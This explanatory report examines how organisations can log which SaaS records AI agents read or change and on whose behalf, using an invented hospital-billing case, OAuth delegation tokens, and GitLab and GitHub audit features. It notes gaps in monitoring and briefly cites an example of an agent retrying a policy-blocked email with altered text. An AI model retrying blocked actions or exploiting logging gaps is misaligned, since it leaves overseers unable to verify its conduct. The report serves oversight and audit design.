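# Fine-grained visibility into what AI agents read and change in SaaS tools

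## How an AI agent reaches company data and what an access record must show

Software as a service (SaaS) is business software that a vendor runs on its own computers and customers use over the internet. Examples include GitHub, where programmers keep code, Slack, where colleagues exchange messages, and many of the electronic health record (EHR) systems in which hospitals keep patients' charts. The vendor holds the customer's data and writes the audit log, the record of who did what in the system and when. Customers can see only the parts of that log that the vendor makes available.

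An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by calling tools. It has some freedom to choose which tools to call and in what order. Organisations now let agents work inside their SaaS systems, often with an employee's access rights. Nobody decides in advance which records an agent will open, so the organisation has to find out afterwards which repositories, chat channels, patient records and financial records it read or changed, and for whom it acted.

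*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early general treatment of the problem, defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. It assessed three ways of getting this information: identifiers that mark a request as coming from an agent, monitoring that flags or stops bad behaviour as it happens, and activity logs for use after an incident. Much of its concern was with regulators and the public. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) still found visibility limited, but was hopeful that developers can design agents to automatically record their own activity in detail, which human agents do not do.

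This aim is now called auditability. Researchers, AI developers and government institutes who met in Singapore in May 2026 for the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety described it as a requirement that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. Decisions are harder to reconstruct and verify than actions, but a reviewer cannot judge a decision to open a patient's chart without knowing which chart the agent opened, so the record of accesses has to come first.

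### Dana's task

In this invented example, Dana works for a company that handles billing for hospitals. On 6 October 2026, a patient complains that invoice 20881 charges for an hour's consultation when the visit took 25 minutes. Dana asks the company's agent to find out why the invoice is wrong and to fix the cause. The agent accesses data eight times in twelve minutes.

| Time | What the agent does | Operation | What remains in the SaaS system without a log |
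| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:02 | Searches Slack for the invoice number and "visit length" | Search | Nothing |
| 10:03 | Reads the channel #billing-errors | Read | Nothing |
| 10:04 | Reads the channel #rule-changes | Read | Nothing |
| 10:06 | Clones (downloads a full copy of) the code repository billing-rules | Read | Nothing |
| 10:08 | Opens patient 4471's encounter (one visit) of 22 September | Read | Nothing |
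| 10:09 | Reads the patient's billing account, 7730 | Read | Nothing |
| 10:11 | Corrects invoice 20881 from \$412 to \$236 | Change | The new amount |
| 10:14 | Uploads a corrected rule and opens a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before it takes effect | Create | The proposed code and the pull request |

Through the channels, the agent found a billing rule that a programmer had changed on 18 September. One line of the new rule charged every visit over 20 minutes as an hour. Dana got a short explanation and a corrected invoice, and she was satisfied. Suppose that in November the hospital's privacy officer asks which parts of patient 4471's record the agent opened, and on whose authority.

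### The path of one request

In the access at 10:08, Dana's instruction goes first to the application that runs the agent, which sends it to the language model with a list of available tools. Many applications do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call tools that a server offers. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the language model finds and invokes them based on its reading of the context. Here, the model selected the tool that fetches an encounter and filled in the patient and the date, although Dana never asked for an encounter.

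At this point the model has produced a tool call, a structured request with a name and arguments, and nothing has reached the EHR system yet. The application, which MCP calls the host, passes the call to a client, a component that talks to exactly one server. The server may run on Dana's machine or remotely, for instance with the SaaS vendor. Client and server together are one form of connector, the software that links an agent to a SaaS system and holds or obtains its credential. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives an example call to a weather tool, which contains the tool's name, a city, a choice of units, and some data about the protocol and the client. The client should also include its name and version unless configured not to. The stated purpose of those fields is debugging and compatibility, and the call has no field that identifies a person.

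A request is linked to a person, if at all, through its credential. Dana approved the connector once, on the EHR system's login page, and the connector received an access token in place of her password. It presents this token when it calls the SaaS vendor's API, the interface through which programs use the system. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2022), a draft from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, defines a token as a credential that represents a set of access attributes such as scope and lifetime. The API checks the token, fetches the encounter from the database and returns it. The text returns along the same path to the model, which uses it to choose the next step.

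Several parties could have kept a log of this one read, and their logs would differ:

- The operator of the agent can record Dana's instruction, every tool call with its arguments, and every result. This is the session trace.
- If the company has placed a gateway (a server that passes on calls and records them) between agent and tools, the gateway can record each call that goes through it.
- The operator of the connector can record the tool call, the API requests that followed from it, and the token it used.
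- The SaaS vendor can record the API request, the account behind the token, the object and the outcome.

Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that whoever runs an agent can generally see all its outputs, while a tool provider sees only those that concern its own service. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes this split a design principle. The host keeps the full conversation history, and servers should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers. This helps confidentiality, but it also means that the EHR vendor's log can show the read at 10:08 and not the Slack search that led to it or Dana's reason for asking.

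The Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July moved tool names into an HTTP header, so a gateway can read them without opening the message body. The arguments are still in the body, so a gateway that logs only headers would record that the agent fetched an encounter, but not whose. The release also removed the protocol's session identifier and made each request independent. This lets any copy of a server answer any request, but an investigator can no longer rely on the protocol to show that eight calls belonged to one task. To connect several calls, a server must now issue its own reference for the model to pass back.

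These details affect a good deal of traffic, though the two figures here come from interested parties. The project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Its announcement also quotes a director at Honeycomb, a service for analysing how software behaves, who said agents made nearly 20% of interactive queries there.

### The fields of an access record

Security standards define the general contents of a log entry, but they were not written with agents in mind. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces the requirement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that a record establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the individuals, subjects or objects involved. Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* mentions "user or process identifiers"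 in its guidance. The "or" is too weak for agents, because an agent's action involves both a user and a process, and an investigator needs to identify both.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the tool call. It describes each call by the chain of people and programs whose authority the call relies on, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of what the person delegated, the session, and the evidence of where the request came from. Combined with the NIST list, this gives eight fields for a useful access record. Here they are for the read at 10:08, in a good record and in a poor one.

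| Field | Complete record | Poor record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Dana, user 118 | Missing |
| Agent | Billing assistant, version 3.2 | "integration-service" |
| Session | Task 9f2c | Missing |
| Object | Patient 4471, encounter of 22 September, visit summary | "encounters" |
| Operation | Read | "API call" |
| Time | 6 October 2026, 10:08:14 UTC | 6 October 2026 |
| Outcome | Allowed; one visit summary returned | Missing |
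| Authority | Dana's token, permission to read encounters; task: invoice 20881 | Missing |

With the complete record, the privacy officer has her answer in a minute. From the poor record, she can learn only that some software did something with an unidentified patient's encounter that day. If thirty employees use agents through the same service account (an account that belongs to software rather than a person), any of them may have started the action. A log that names Dana but omits the agent is just as bad, because it makes it look as if she read the chart herself. There are several competing approaches to naming both.

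The session field links the read at 10:08 to the correction at 10:11, which would otherwise look like unrelated events in two different systems. An exact time lets the investigator put events in order, which matters if, for example, Dana withdrew the agent's access that same morning. The record must also name the specific action, because "API call" could mean either viewing a chart or deleting it.

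The outcome of a request is easy to leave out of an access record, because a refused request seems to have done no harm. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that queries customer records and sends an email. The log includes both actions but omits a first email that a policy check blocked, a second attempt with altered text, and a human's approval of that attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy throughout or tried to get around it.

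Nian and colleagues also prove a proposition that they admit is not deep. If a rule depends on a certain field and no relevant entry contains that field, the log cannot show whether anyone broke the rule, however many entries it has. Suppose the hospital's contract lets an agent open an encounter only for a named billing query. The poor record has no authority field, so even ten million records like it would not show whether the company complied. The paper also distinguishes coverage (whether an access appears in the log at all) from fidelity (whether its entry has the needed fields). The poor record provides coverage but lacks fidelity.

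### How finely to name the object

"Object" can refer to things of very different sizes. A code repository contains files, and a chat channel contains threads of messages. A patient has encounters, each with notes. In finance, a customer has accounts, each with transactions. A log can record the object at any of these levels.

A coarse entry usually covers more data than the agent accessed. If the EHR log records only that the agent opened patient 4471's record, the privacy officer cannot rule out that it read notes from a psychiatric admission years earlier. The entry "Read #billing-errors" covers a channel that goes back to 2021, though the agent may have fetched only the latest fifty messages. The clone at 10:06 is an exception. The agent copied the whole repository, so a repository-level entry is exact if it also identifies the version.

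Chan and colleagues point out that more detailed logging costs more to keep, takes more expertise to analyse and raises more serious privacy concerns. In Dana's case, a log that stored the returned text would become a second copy of the patient's chart. Storing identifiers instead avoids most of that privacy problem. On balance, it seems better to log the identifier of the smallest unit the system returned, because an analyst can group messages by channel later but can't split a channel-level entry back into messages.

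### Why reads are harder to see than changes

A change leaves the data in a new state. Even if the billing system had no log, someone could compare the patient's old invoice with the new one and see that \$412 had become \$236. The pull request is itself a record of the author, the time and the altered line.

A read does not change the data, so inspecting the encounter later will not show that the agent opened it. If the EHR system did not log the read when it happened, the only evidence left is on the agent's side. Six of Dana's eight accesses are reads. Searches are harder to record fully than the other reads, because the results can show the agent parts of messages from channels it never opens, and a log that keeps the search terms but not the results misses those parts.

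Surapani and colleagues treat both reads and writes as tool calls that need authorisation, though they grant that the consequences differ. When the concern is confidentiality, the read may be the entire harm, and anyone investigating a leak has to establish what was read. Nian and colleagues open their paper with a scenario in which an agent sends an email and the recipient reports the next day that the email disclosed information it should not have. Only a log of reads can show which customer records the agent had opened before writing it.

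### What an agent may access and what it did access

Administrators can usually look up an agent's permissions, but these don't show what the agent actually did. Dana's token may allow the agent to read the encounters of all 40,000 patients whose bills the company handles, though it read only one. After a leak, a list of permissions gives only an upper limit on the damage. Without an access log, the company may have to assume that all 40,000 patients were affected and warn them.

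An access log shows that the agent opened an encounter, but someone still has to decide whether it was entitled to. That person needs the permissions as they stood at 10:08 on 6 October, because an administrator may have changed them since. They also need to know the agent's task, because, as Surapani and colleagues stress, an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a specific request. If the agent had opened the encounter of another patient with a similar name, the EHR system would have accepted the token and returned the chart. Only the link to invoice 20881 would have shown that the encounter was unrelated to the agent's task.

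## Recording which agent acted and for whom

Only the credential links a request to a person, so how the connector is set up largely determines whether the privacy officer later finds Dana, her agent, both or neither in the EHR log. An agent can authenticate (prove which account it is using) in four ways.

| How the agent authenticates | Who appears in the EHR log | What the privacy officer cannot tell |
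| --- | --- | --- |
| With Dana's own token or browser session | Dana | Whether Dana or a program opened the chart |
| With a service account that many agents share | "integration-service" | Which agent it was, and which employee it worked for |
| With an identity of its own | Billing assistant | Which employee asked |
| With authority that Dana delegated to it | Dana and the billing assistant | Which task the read belonged to, unless the log also has a session field |

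### What each credential leaves in the log

Letting the agent use Dana's own token is the easiest arrangement. Nobody has to create an account, and the agent can open only what Dana can. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST that this amounts to giving another person your password. It wrote that the agent's actions then look the same as the person's in every audit log, and that an investigator can't tell which of them was responsible for an unauthorised action. Its members had seen private equity firms run assistants on SharePoint and email systems this way.

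An OAuth token can contain the identifier of the program that requested it, and a vendor that logs this identifier can at least see that Dana's request came through a connector. But the identifier is weak evidence of which agent acted, because one registered program may serve several agents, as McGuinness (2026) explains in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposal to the IETF. The registration also may not show who is responsible for the program. South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that MCP relied on a scheme in which any program could register itself without a link to an accountable developer or company.

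A shared service account hides which employee an agent is working for. It also needs enough access for everyone's tasks, so the agent may be able to open charts that the employee could not.

A separate identity suits an agent that works without a requester, such as one that checks all new invoices every night, because the log needs only the agent's name to show who acted. If an agent did Dana's task under its own identity, that name would not show whom it acted for, and the company would have to find her through the session trace. South notes that one agent may alternate between independent work and work for a person. A log entry with only the agent's name is then ambiguous unless the log also records which kind of work it was.

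South describes an "auditability gap" in which systems, as of October 2025, often logged an agent's call on a user's behalf as if the user had made it. The paper's remedy is delegation, in which the credential contains separate identifiers for the person and the agent.

### Putting two names in one token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the IETF's main standard for this. It distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Under impersonation, a program receives some of a user's rights, and systems that receive its token cannot tell the program from the user. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token records that it is acting for the user.

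Both begin with a request to an authorization server, the server that issues tokens. For the read at 10:08, a delegated exchange could run like this:

1. Dana logs in, and the agent's application receives a token that identifies her.
2. The application also holds a token that identifies the billing assistant.
3. The connector sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for a new one to use with the EHR system. Dana's token is the "subject token" in this request, and the agent's is the "actor token". The connector can also state which permissions it wants.
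4. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana. Her token may contain a "may_act" claim, which names a party that is allowed to do so.
5. The server returns the new token, and the connector presents it to the EHR system's API.

The new token is often a JSON Web Token, a signed text made up of named statements that the standards call claims. Without its signature, Dana's might read:

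```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.billing.example",
  "aud": "https://ehr.example",
  "exp": 1791281580,
  "scope": "encounters.read",
  "sub": "user-118",
  "act": { "sub": "billing-assistant" }
}
```

The "iss" claim gives the issuer, "aud" the system that should accept the token, and "exp" the moment it expires, in seconds since 1970 (here, 10:13 that morning). The main "sub" claim, short for subject, identifies Dana. The "act" claim, short for actor, identifies the agent. An EHR system that reads both can write this line:

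```
2026-10-06T10:08:14Z user=118 agent=billing-assistant read encounter=4471/2026-09-22 allowed
```

That is most of a complete access record, but it lacks the session and the reason for the read because RFC 8693 defines no claim for either. In the line, "user=118" means only that the agent used Dana's authority, and Dana may not have asked for the encounter.

A company can also use token exchange and still get logs that name only Dana. The actor token is optional, and an exchange without one can only produce impersonation. Even when the connector sends both tokens, the authorization server may issue a new one that names only Dana. A buyer who hears that a product "supports token exchange" should ask to see a token and check that it names both the user and the agent.

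### When one agent calls another

Suppose the billing assistant hands the chart to a specialised agent, chart-reader. That agent can exchange the token it received for a new one, and the authorization server can record the extra step by placing one "act" claim inside another:

```json
"sub": "user-118",
"act": {
  "sub": "chart-reader",
  "act": { "sub": "billing-assistant" }
}
```

The outermost actor is making the current request, and the most deeply nested one acted first. Here, chart-reader is requesting the encounter after the billing assistant called it, and both are acting on Dana's authority. Jones and colleagues require the EHR system to base its decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor, with earlier actors included for information. An investigator would still want those earlier actors in the log, because the billing assistant may have passed on a bad instruction.

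It is less clear how far to trust those inner names. McGuinness warns that when a server copies earlier actors' names into the latest token, this does not mean it has verified those actors. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, another proposal to the IETF, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) object that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating such a chain over several exchanges. They define six variants to fill the gap, including one that discloses the full chain, one that discloses part of it and one that discloses only the current actor. The last is better for confidentiality, but the EHR vendor's log could then name chart-reader and have no record of the billing assistant.

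Nested claims also form a single line, but Surapani and colleagues observe that delegation can branch and merge. One sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts for part of a task) might read the channels while another reads the chart, and a third might use both results to correct the invoice. The token behind the correction can record who called the third sub-agent, but it has no natural place for the two whose findings led to the new amount.

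In the simplest design, the main agent gives all its sub-agents the same token, so every access appears under "billing-assistant". If one sub-agent opened the wrong patient's chart after reading a misleading message, the EHR log wouldn't show which one. Surapani and colleagues treat sub-agents as a separate layer of authority because they may have their own instructions, memory and credentials. When sub-agents share a credential, an investigator can tell them apart only from the session trace, and only if the operator recorded which sub-agent made each call.

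The reverse case, one agent with several requesters, is also hard to record. If Dana and two colleagues direct an agent together in a chat channel, they may have different permissions, but the token has one main subject. South found no widely used protocol for shared agents. A company could record whoever sent the latest message as the requester, but someone else may have given the instruction that led to the agent's action.

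### From the token to the log

A token that names both the agent and the party it acts for helps only if the SaaS system accepts it and logs both names. RFC 8693 covers how a program requests and receives a token. It does not require the SaaS system to log the agent's name, and it does not specify which issuers that system should trust.

Trust between companies is the harder part in Dana's case. South judged that existing OAuth methods work well when one organisation controls the agent, the login system and the tools, but may be inadequate when a task involves several organisations. Dana's task uses a chat service, a code host, an EHR system and a billing system. Each vendor would have to accept tokens from her company's authorization server, or exchange them for its own tokens that still include the agent's name.

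The name can also be lost at the connector. OAuth secures the connection between the MCP client and the MCP server, but the server still has to log in to the SaaS system behind it. South reported in 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised this second login and that it often relied on custom code. If that code uses one fixed key for everybody, the EHR log records "integration-service" instead of the name, even if the first connection handles delegation well.

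A gateway can cause the same loss by design. South recommends using gateways as translators for older systems that do not support agents. The gateway checks the detailed token, then swaps it for the simple key that the older system accepts. This is practical, but the SaaS log then records only the key's account. Only the gateway's log identifies both the agent and the user, so an investigator must match entries in the two logs by time and object.

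Even where both sides support the "act" claim, they may fill it in differently. McGuinness lists three gaps: systems use "sub" for people, service accounts and agents alike, with no standard way to mark which is which; different kinds of token represent the actor differently; and an authorization server has no standard way to find out whether a SaaS system supports actor claims. The draft would add the issuer of the actor's identifier, so that two companies' "billing-assistant" agents could not be confused, and a label that classifies the actor, for example as an AI agent. It deliberately leaves each organisation to decide which agents may act for whom.

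An agent's token may keep working after the user withdraws access because, according to Jones and colleagues, an exchange is a single event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If Dana withdrew the agent's access at 10:09, the token issued at 10:08 might work until it expired, and the log would then contain reads in her name that she no longer allowed. A five-minute lifetime keeps that period short, which is a good reason to prefer it to a month-long one.

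### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab, a code-hosting service, already records both the agent and the person it acted for when one of its own Duo agents runs. By default, a Duo session runs under what GitLab calls a composite identity. For these sessions, according to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, the log field "author_id" holds the number of a service account, which therefore appears as the event's author. The fields "human_author_id", "human_author_name" and "human_author_username" identify the person who started the session.

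If billing-rules were on GitLab and Dana had a Duo agent prepare the corrected rule, a search for events that Dana authored would not find the change. The reviewer would have to check the human author fields or filter the list of sessions by the person who triggered them. This extra step is a minor inconvenience compared with wrongly recording Dana as the author of the code.

The design fails when a session uses a person's own token, because GitLab then records that person as the author and leaves out the human author fields. Readers of GitLab's report on AI activity can still tell that an agent acted. Once someone copies the entry into a general log, readers could easily mistake it for a record of something Dana did without an agent.

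GitLab's feature is in beta and is available only on the two paid tiers, Premium and Ultimate. GitLab stores these events only after an administrator turns storage on, but it can stream them to another system without that setting. A customer that runs its own AI gateway must configure it to forward events, or the dashboard stays empty. For some automated flows, GitLab keeps the tool names and timing but not the content, so an entry may not show what the agent read.

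GitHub and Slack also have their own agent fields. GitLab's version shows that a vendor can record which agent acted and for whom without a finished standard, at least when it runs both the agent and the system the agent works in.

### Agents that operate a browser or desktop

All of this depends on the agent calling an API. Some agents instead look at the screen, click and type. Dana could log in to the EHR system in her browser and let such an agent find the encounter. The system would record her session, her computer and a series of page views. South writes that these agents in effect impersonate the user and bypass API controls, and that their actions are nearly impossible to tell from the user's.

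A vendor might guess from the speed or regularity of the activity whether Dana or the agent was acting, but a guess is poor evidence in a privacy inquiry. Dana may also have clicked through some of the pages herself in the same session, so attributing the whole session to either one could be wrong.

One remedy under discussion at the IETF is Web Bot Auth, in which an agent's platform adds a cryptographic signature to each web request so that the website can check which platform sent it. South reports interest from the web infrastructure companies Cloudflare, Vercel and Browserbase. The method is meant to let well-behaved agents into sites that block bots, and the signature does not show that Dana delegated anything. However, a SaaS vendor could log the signature next to the name on the browser session, which would identify the person and at least the agent's platform. This would not help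 when an agent operates Dana's ordinary browser through her desktop, because the browser would send its usual unsigned requests.

Agents on an employee's computer are even harder to track. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of a NIST post from August 2026, relays the warning that an agent running under the user's local account can easily pass for the user across many systems and is hard to list in a central register. Asking Dana to approve each step would record her decisions, but the same account reports NIST's concern that people who get constant requests approve them by reflex, in which case a log of approvals would be weak evidence of what Dana actually decided.

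### Standards and products in 2026

NIST took up the problem through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed linking users' identities to agents and each action to the agent that took it. They invited comments from 5 February to 2 April. Much of the paper consists of questions, including how to tie an agent's action back to a human authorisation and how to make its logs tamper-proof. The project covers agents inside organisations and, for now, leaves out external agents from untrusted sources.

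The paper drew over 600 responses. On 27 August, NIST took a firmer position, saying that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. Two months later, Booth and three colleagues published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to the summary of the ten tenets in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

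NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, but in November 2026 the guide was still some way off. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for super intelligence, is now the US government's term for AI), still listed the status as soliciting comments. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a 10 November conference talk by a co-author of the concept paper, called the demonstration project "planned". NIST has settled what it wants, but it will not have a tested design for companies that need one this year.

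RFC 8693 is an approved IETF standard, but the proposals to make its actor claims consistent are individual drafts. Anyone may submit such a draft, and each version expires after six months at most. McGuinness's April version had an expiry date of 1 November 2026, and the June version by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December. Both drafts show that engineers from several companies see the gap, but SaaS vendors don't have to follow either one.

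Companies that sell login systems have moved faster. In October 2025, South named Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and a product from Okta among the services that let an administrator register, approve and audit agents much as they would employees. South also found that these services worked together only to a limited extent. Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity* reported that no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026. Dana's company can use this kind of register to see which agents it has and who owns them, but the agent's name will appear in the EHR log only if the EHR vendor reads it from the token and records it.

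Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably let an organisation trace every consequential action to a person, keep the action within what that person delegated, and allow the person to contest it afterwards.

### What an identity for every agent costs

The strictest approach gives each running agent its own identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity bound to facts that a system can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. Systems would check it again at every critical operation. An administrator could then cut off one altered or compromised agent without stopping the rest, and the audit trail would tie each action to a particular agent in a known state. If a fault in version 3.2 of the billing assistant made it open the wrong charts, the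 company could find every read by that version.

The number of identities grows quickly. If thirty employees each give the agent twenty tasks a day and every task gets its own identity, that makes 600 identities a day, or 150,000 in a year of 250 working days. If each task also starts three sub-agents with their own identities, the total is 600,000. Software can issue them, but each still needs a responsible owner, suitable permissions and an end date. When an employee leaves, someone else has to take over their agents.

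When a company retires an agent's identity, it should remove that identity from every connected system as well as let its token expire. South stresses that a revoked agent may still have registrations and trust relationships that an attacker could revive. Work is under way to extend SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting user accounts across systems, to agents for this purpose. The company also has to keep a history of what the agent was, which version it ran and who started it. If it erases all record of agent "7c1e" in October, the privacy officer who finds that name in the log in November can't tell which agent it refers to.

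That history also creates a privacy risk. South notes that the traceability needed for an audit can be used to track people across systems. For example, a complete record of what Dana's agents did would show nearly all of her working day.

A simpler arrangement gives each agent one lasting identity, with short-lived tokens that each carry a task number. The privacy officer would probably get equally good answers, provided that sub-agents had their own names. In an emergency, though, disabling the billing assistant's identity would stop it for all thirty employees at once. Booth and colleagues asked in February whether the details of an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. For a billing company, the lasting identity with task numbers seems the better place to start. The case for separate identities is stronger where an agent can move money or change a patient's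 treatment.

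## Code repositories on GitHub

Dana's company keeps its billing-rules repository on GitHub. GitHub has no single log of what an agent did with the code, so an investigator may have to check five records, some of which expire within days.

| Record | What it covers | How a company gets it | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit events | Settings, permissions, membership, pull requests | Web page, export, API or stream | 180 days |
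| Agent events | The audit events in which an agent acted | Same as audit events | 180 days |
| Git events | Each clone, fetch and push | Export, API or stream | 7 days |
| API request events | Some single requests to private repositories | Stream only, after an owner turns them on | As long as the company keeps its copy |
| Copilot session records | Prompts, responses and tool calls | Stream or API, in preview | 48 hours through the API |

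### Audit events and Git events

A company's top-level GitHub account, called an enterprise, contains organisations, which own the repositories. According to GitHub's *What are audit logs?*, the enterprise audit log goes back 180 days but shows only the last three months unless the reader enters a date range. GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization* gives the same period for a single organisation's log. Only the organisation's owners can open that log, so the hospital's privacy officer would have to ask the billing company for a copy.

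Most audit events concern administration. GitHub's *Événements du journal d’audit pour votre entreprise*, the French edition of its event list for enterprises, has entries for a new member, a changed billing email and an app that gains access to more repositories. The app entries help show what an agent could have read on a given day. Another event records a rejected attempt to update a branch (a line of development in the code). If Dana's agent had first tried to push its corrected rule straight into a protected live version, the log would record the refusal. The list appears to have no event for opening a file on GitHub's website, so an agent that read code through Dana's browser would leave no entry.

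GitHub records transfers of code separately, as Git events. Git is the program that tracks versions of the code. The events cover clones, fetches (which bring later changes into an existing copy) and pushes (which upload changes). GitHub keeps these events for only seven days and does not show them on the audit log's web page.

A company that wants them for longer can stream them to its own storage or log-analysis system. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* sets out the limits:

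- The stream contains only activity from the moment an owner turns it on. A company that sets it up after an incident can still export the last seven days of Git events, but nothing older.
- If an owner pauses the stream for up to a week, GitHub sends the missed events later. After a longer pause it sends only the last week's events, and after three weeks it sends none.
- The receiving system may be stricter. Datadog, a monitoring service, accepts only events from the previous 18 hours.
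- GitHub may send the same event twice, so a raw count of clones can be too high.

Deleting or changing the stream creates its own audit event, which would help an investigator who finds a gap determine whether someone caused it.

### Cloning a repository and reading one file

Suppose the connector used Dana's token to clone billing-rules at 10:06. With invented values, the Git event could include these fields:

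```json
{
  "action": "git.clone",
  "@timestamp": 1791281160000,
  "actor": "dana-billing",
  "repo": "medbill/billing-rules",
  "token_id": 55120,
  "user_agent": "git/2.51.0",
  "transport_protocol_name": "http"
}
```

After the clone, the agent reads files from the disk of the machine it runs on, and GitHub can't observe those reads. If the repository contains 1,200 files and six years of earlier versions, including a file of test patients that a programmer deleted in 2023, a full clone downloads all of it. GitHub records the same event whether the agent then opens one file or every file.

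Git can also download only the newest version, but the event has no field that shows whether it did or which version it downloaded. An investigator can often work out the version from the time of the clone and the repository's history, but still has to treat the whole repository as exposed.

The agent could instead have asked GitHub's API for the one file it needed. An API request event for that read might include:

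```json
{
  "action": "api.request",
  "actor": "dana-billing",
  "request_method": "GET",
  "url_path": "/repos/medbill/billing-rules/contents/rules/visit_length.py",
  "query_string": "ref=main",
  "status_code": 200
}
```

Here the path identifies the file, the query string identifies the branch, and the status code shows that the request succeeded. GitHub lists all three fields for API request events, so file-level visibility is possible in principle.

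Whether a company gets it in practice is uncertain. GitHub made these events generally available in January 2025, but an enterprise owner has to turn them on separately from the stream. GitHub's *Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available* says they cover private assets but not requests to public repositories. GitHub also limits them to "security relevant endpoints", meaning certain kinds of request, but doesn't list which ones, so it is unclear from the documentation whether reading a file qualifies. A company can check by reading a known file through the API and looking for the event in its stream.

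Even a logged request may not contain the file's name. GitHub's API also accepts requests for file contents by hash, a code computed from the contents, so someone would have to look up which file had that hash. Queries to GitHub's GraphQL interface all go to the same address, with the details in the body of the request. The event has a field for the body, but GitHub does not specify when that field is filled. For a code search, the event could show the search terms but has no field for the results.

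A smaller company may not have a record of API requests, because the April 2026 version of GitHub's event list for single organisations does not include an API request event.

For a task like Dana's, where the agent only needs to find one changed line, reading through the API is probably better once the company has confirmed that the events arrive. It leaves a more specific record of what the agent read and puts less code on the agent's machine. An agent that has to run the program and its tests usually needs a clone, and then only agent-side records can show which files it opened.

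### Which events identify an agent

Both examples contain only Dana's name. GitHub has added fields that mark an agent's actions. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes three of them:

- "actor_is_agent" is true when an AI agent performed the action.
- "agent_session_id" identifies the session that produced the event.
- "user" identifies the person who initiated it.

If GitHub's Copilot agent had opened the pull request for Dana, the event would contain most of the information in a complete access record. An owner can find such events for 180 days with the filter "actor:Copilot".

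In the November 2026 version of GitHub's published event list, the fields for clones, fetches, pushes and API requests, the events that show reads of code, include neither the agent marker nor the session number. An investigator therefore can't filter those events by session, though the account name may still identify Copilot if it acts under its own account. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* nevertheless promises "full visibility" and describes the agent marker as part of each log entry.

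The session number is also missing from some changes. The event for opening a pull request includes it, but the event for closing one has only the agent marker. GitHub announced another event, "agent_session.task", for sessions that start, finish or fail, but the November list has no such category. The documentation may be out of date, so a company should check its own log for the event before building a procedure that depends on it.

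It is less clear how far the fields cover agents other than Copilot. GitHub says its agents page automatically filters the audit log for Copilot and third-party agents, so it must have some way to recognise those agents in the log. But the documentation for the fields gives only Copilot as an example and does not define which third-party agents GitHub marks. The marker most likely covers those that run through GitHub's own agent features. Nothing in the documentation suggests that GitHub detects an agent that simply uses a developer's token.

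### Copilot session records

Copilot session records could fill part of the gap in records of what agents read, because they include tool calls. GitHub can stream the prompts, responses and tool calls from its cloud agents, its command-line tool and Copilot in several code editors. The feature entered public preview in July 2026, and GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise* still described it as a preview in late November.

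Many companies cannot use the preview, which is open only to enterprises with managed users (accounts that the company creates and controls in place of employees' personal ones) and to those that use GitHub's data residency service. An owner can stream the records continuously or fetch the last 48 hours of them through the API. A company that has no stream and discovers a problem after 48 hours can no longer get the records through the API.

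Each record is one request to Copilot or one response from it. According to GitHub, its fields include the user, the time, the part of the Copilot API involved and the body. It has no separate field for the repository, the file or the session number used in the audit log, so an investigator must search the bodies to find which files the agent read. Each record also has an identifier for the GitHub request, but GitHub does not document whether it matches any identifier in the audit log.

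GitHub also truncates a body if needed to keep the record within 1 MB, and marks it as truncated. Agents often resend the earlier conversation to the model at each step, so the later records of a long session are the most likely to lose text. The missing text could include a file's name or contents. A complete body may contain a second copy of the code that the agent read.

GitHub has a list of agent sessions from the last 24 hours. *Discover and manage agent activity with new session filters* (GitHub, 2026) reports that GitHub added searches by repository, status and the user who started the session. The list would show who has an agent working on billing-rules today, but it wouldn't answer the privacy officer's question in November, because the sessions would be more than 24 hours old by then.

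### Three agents on the same task

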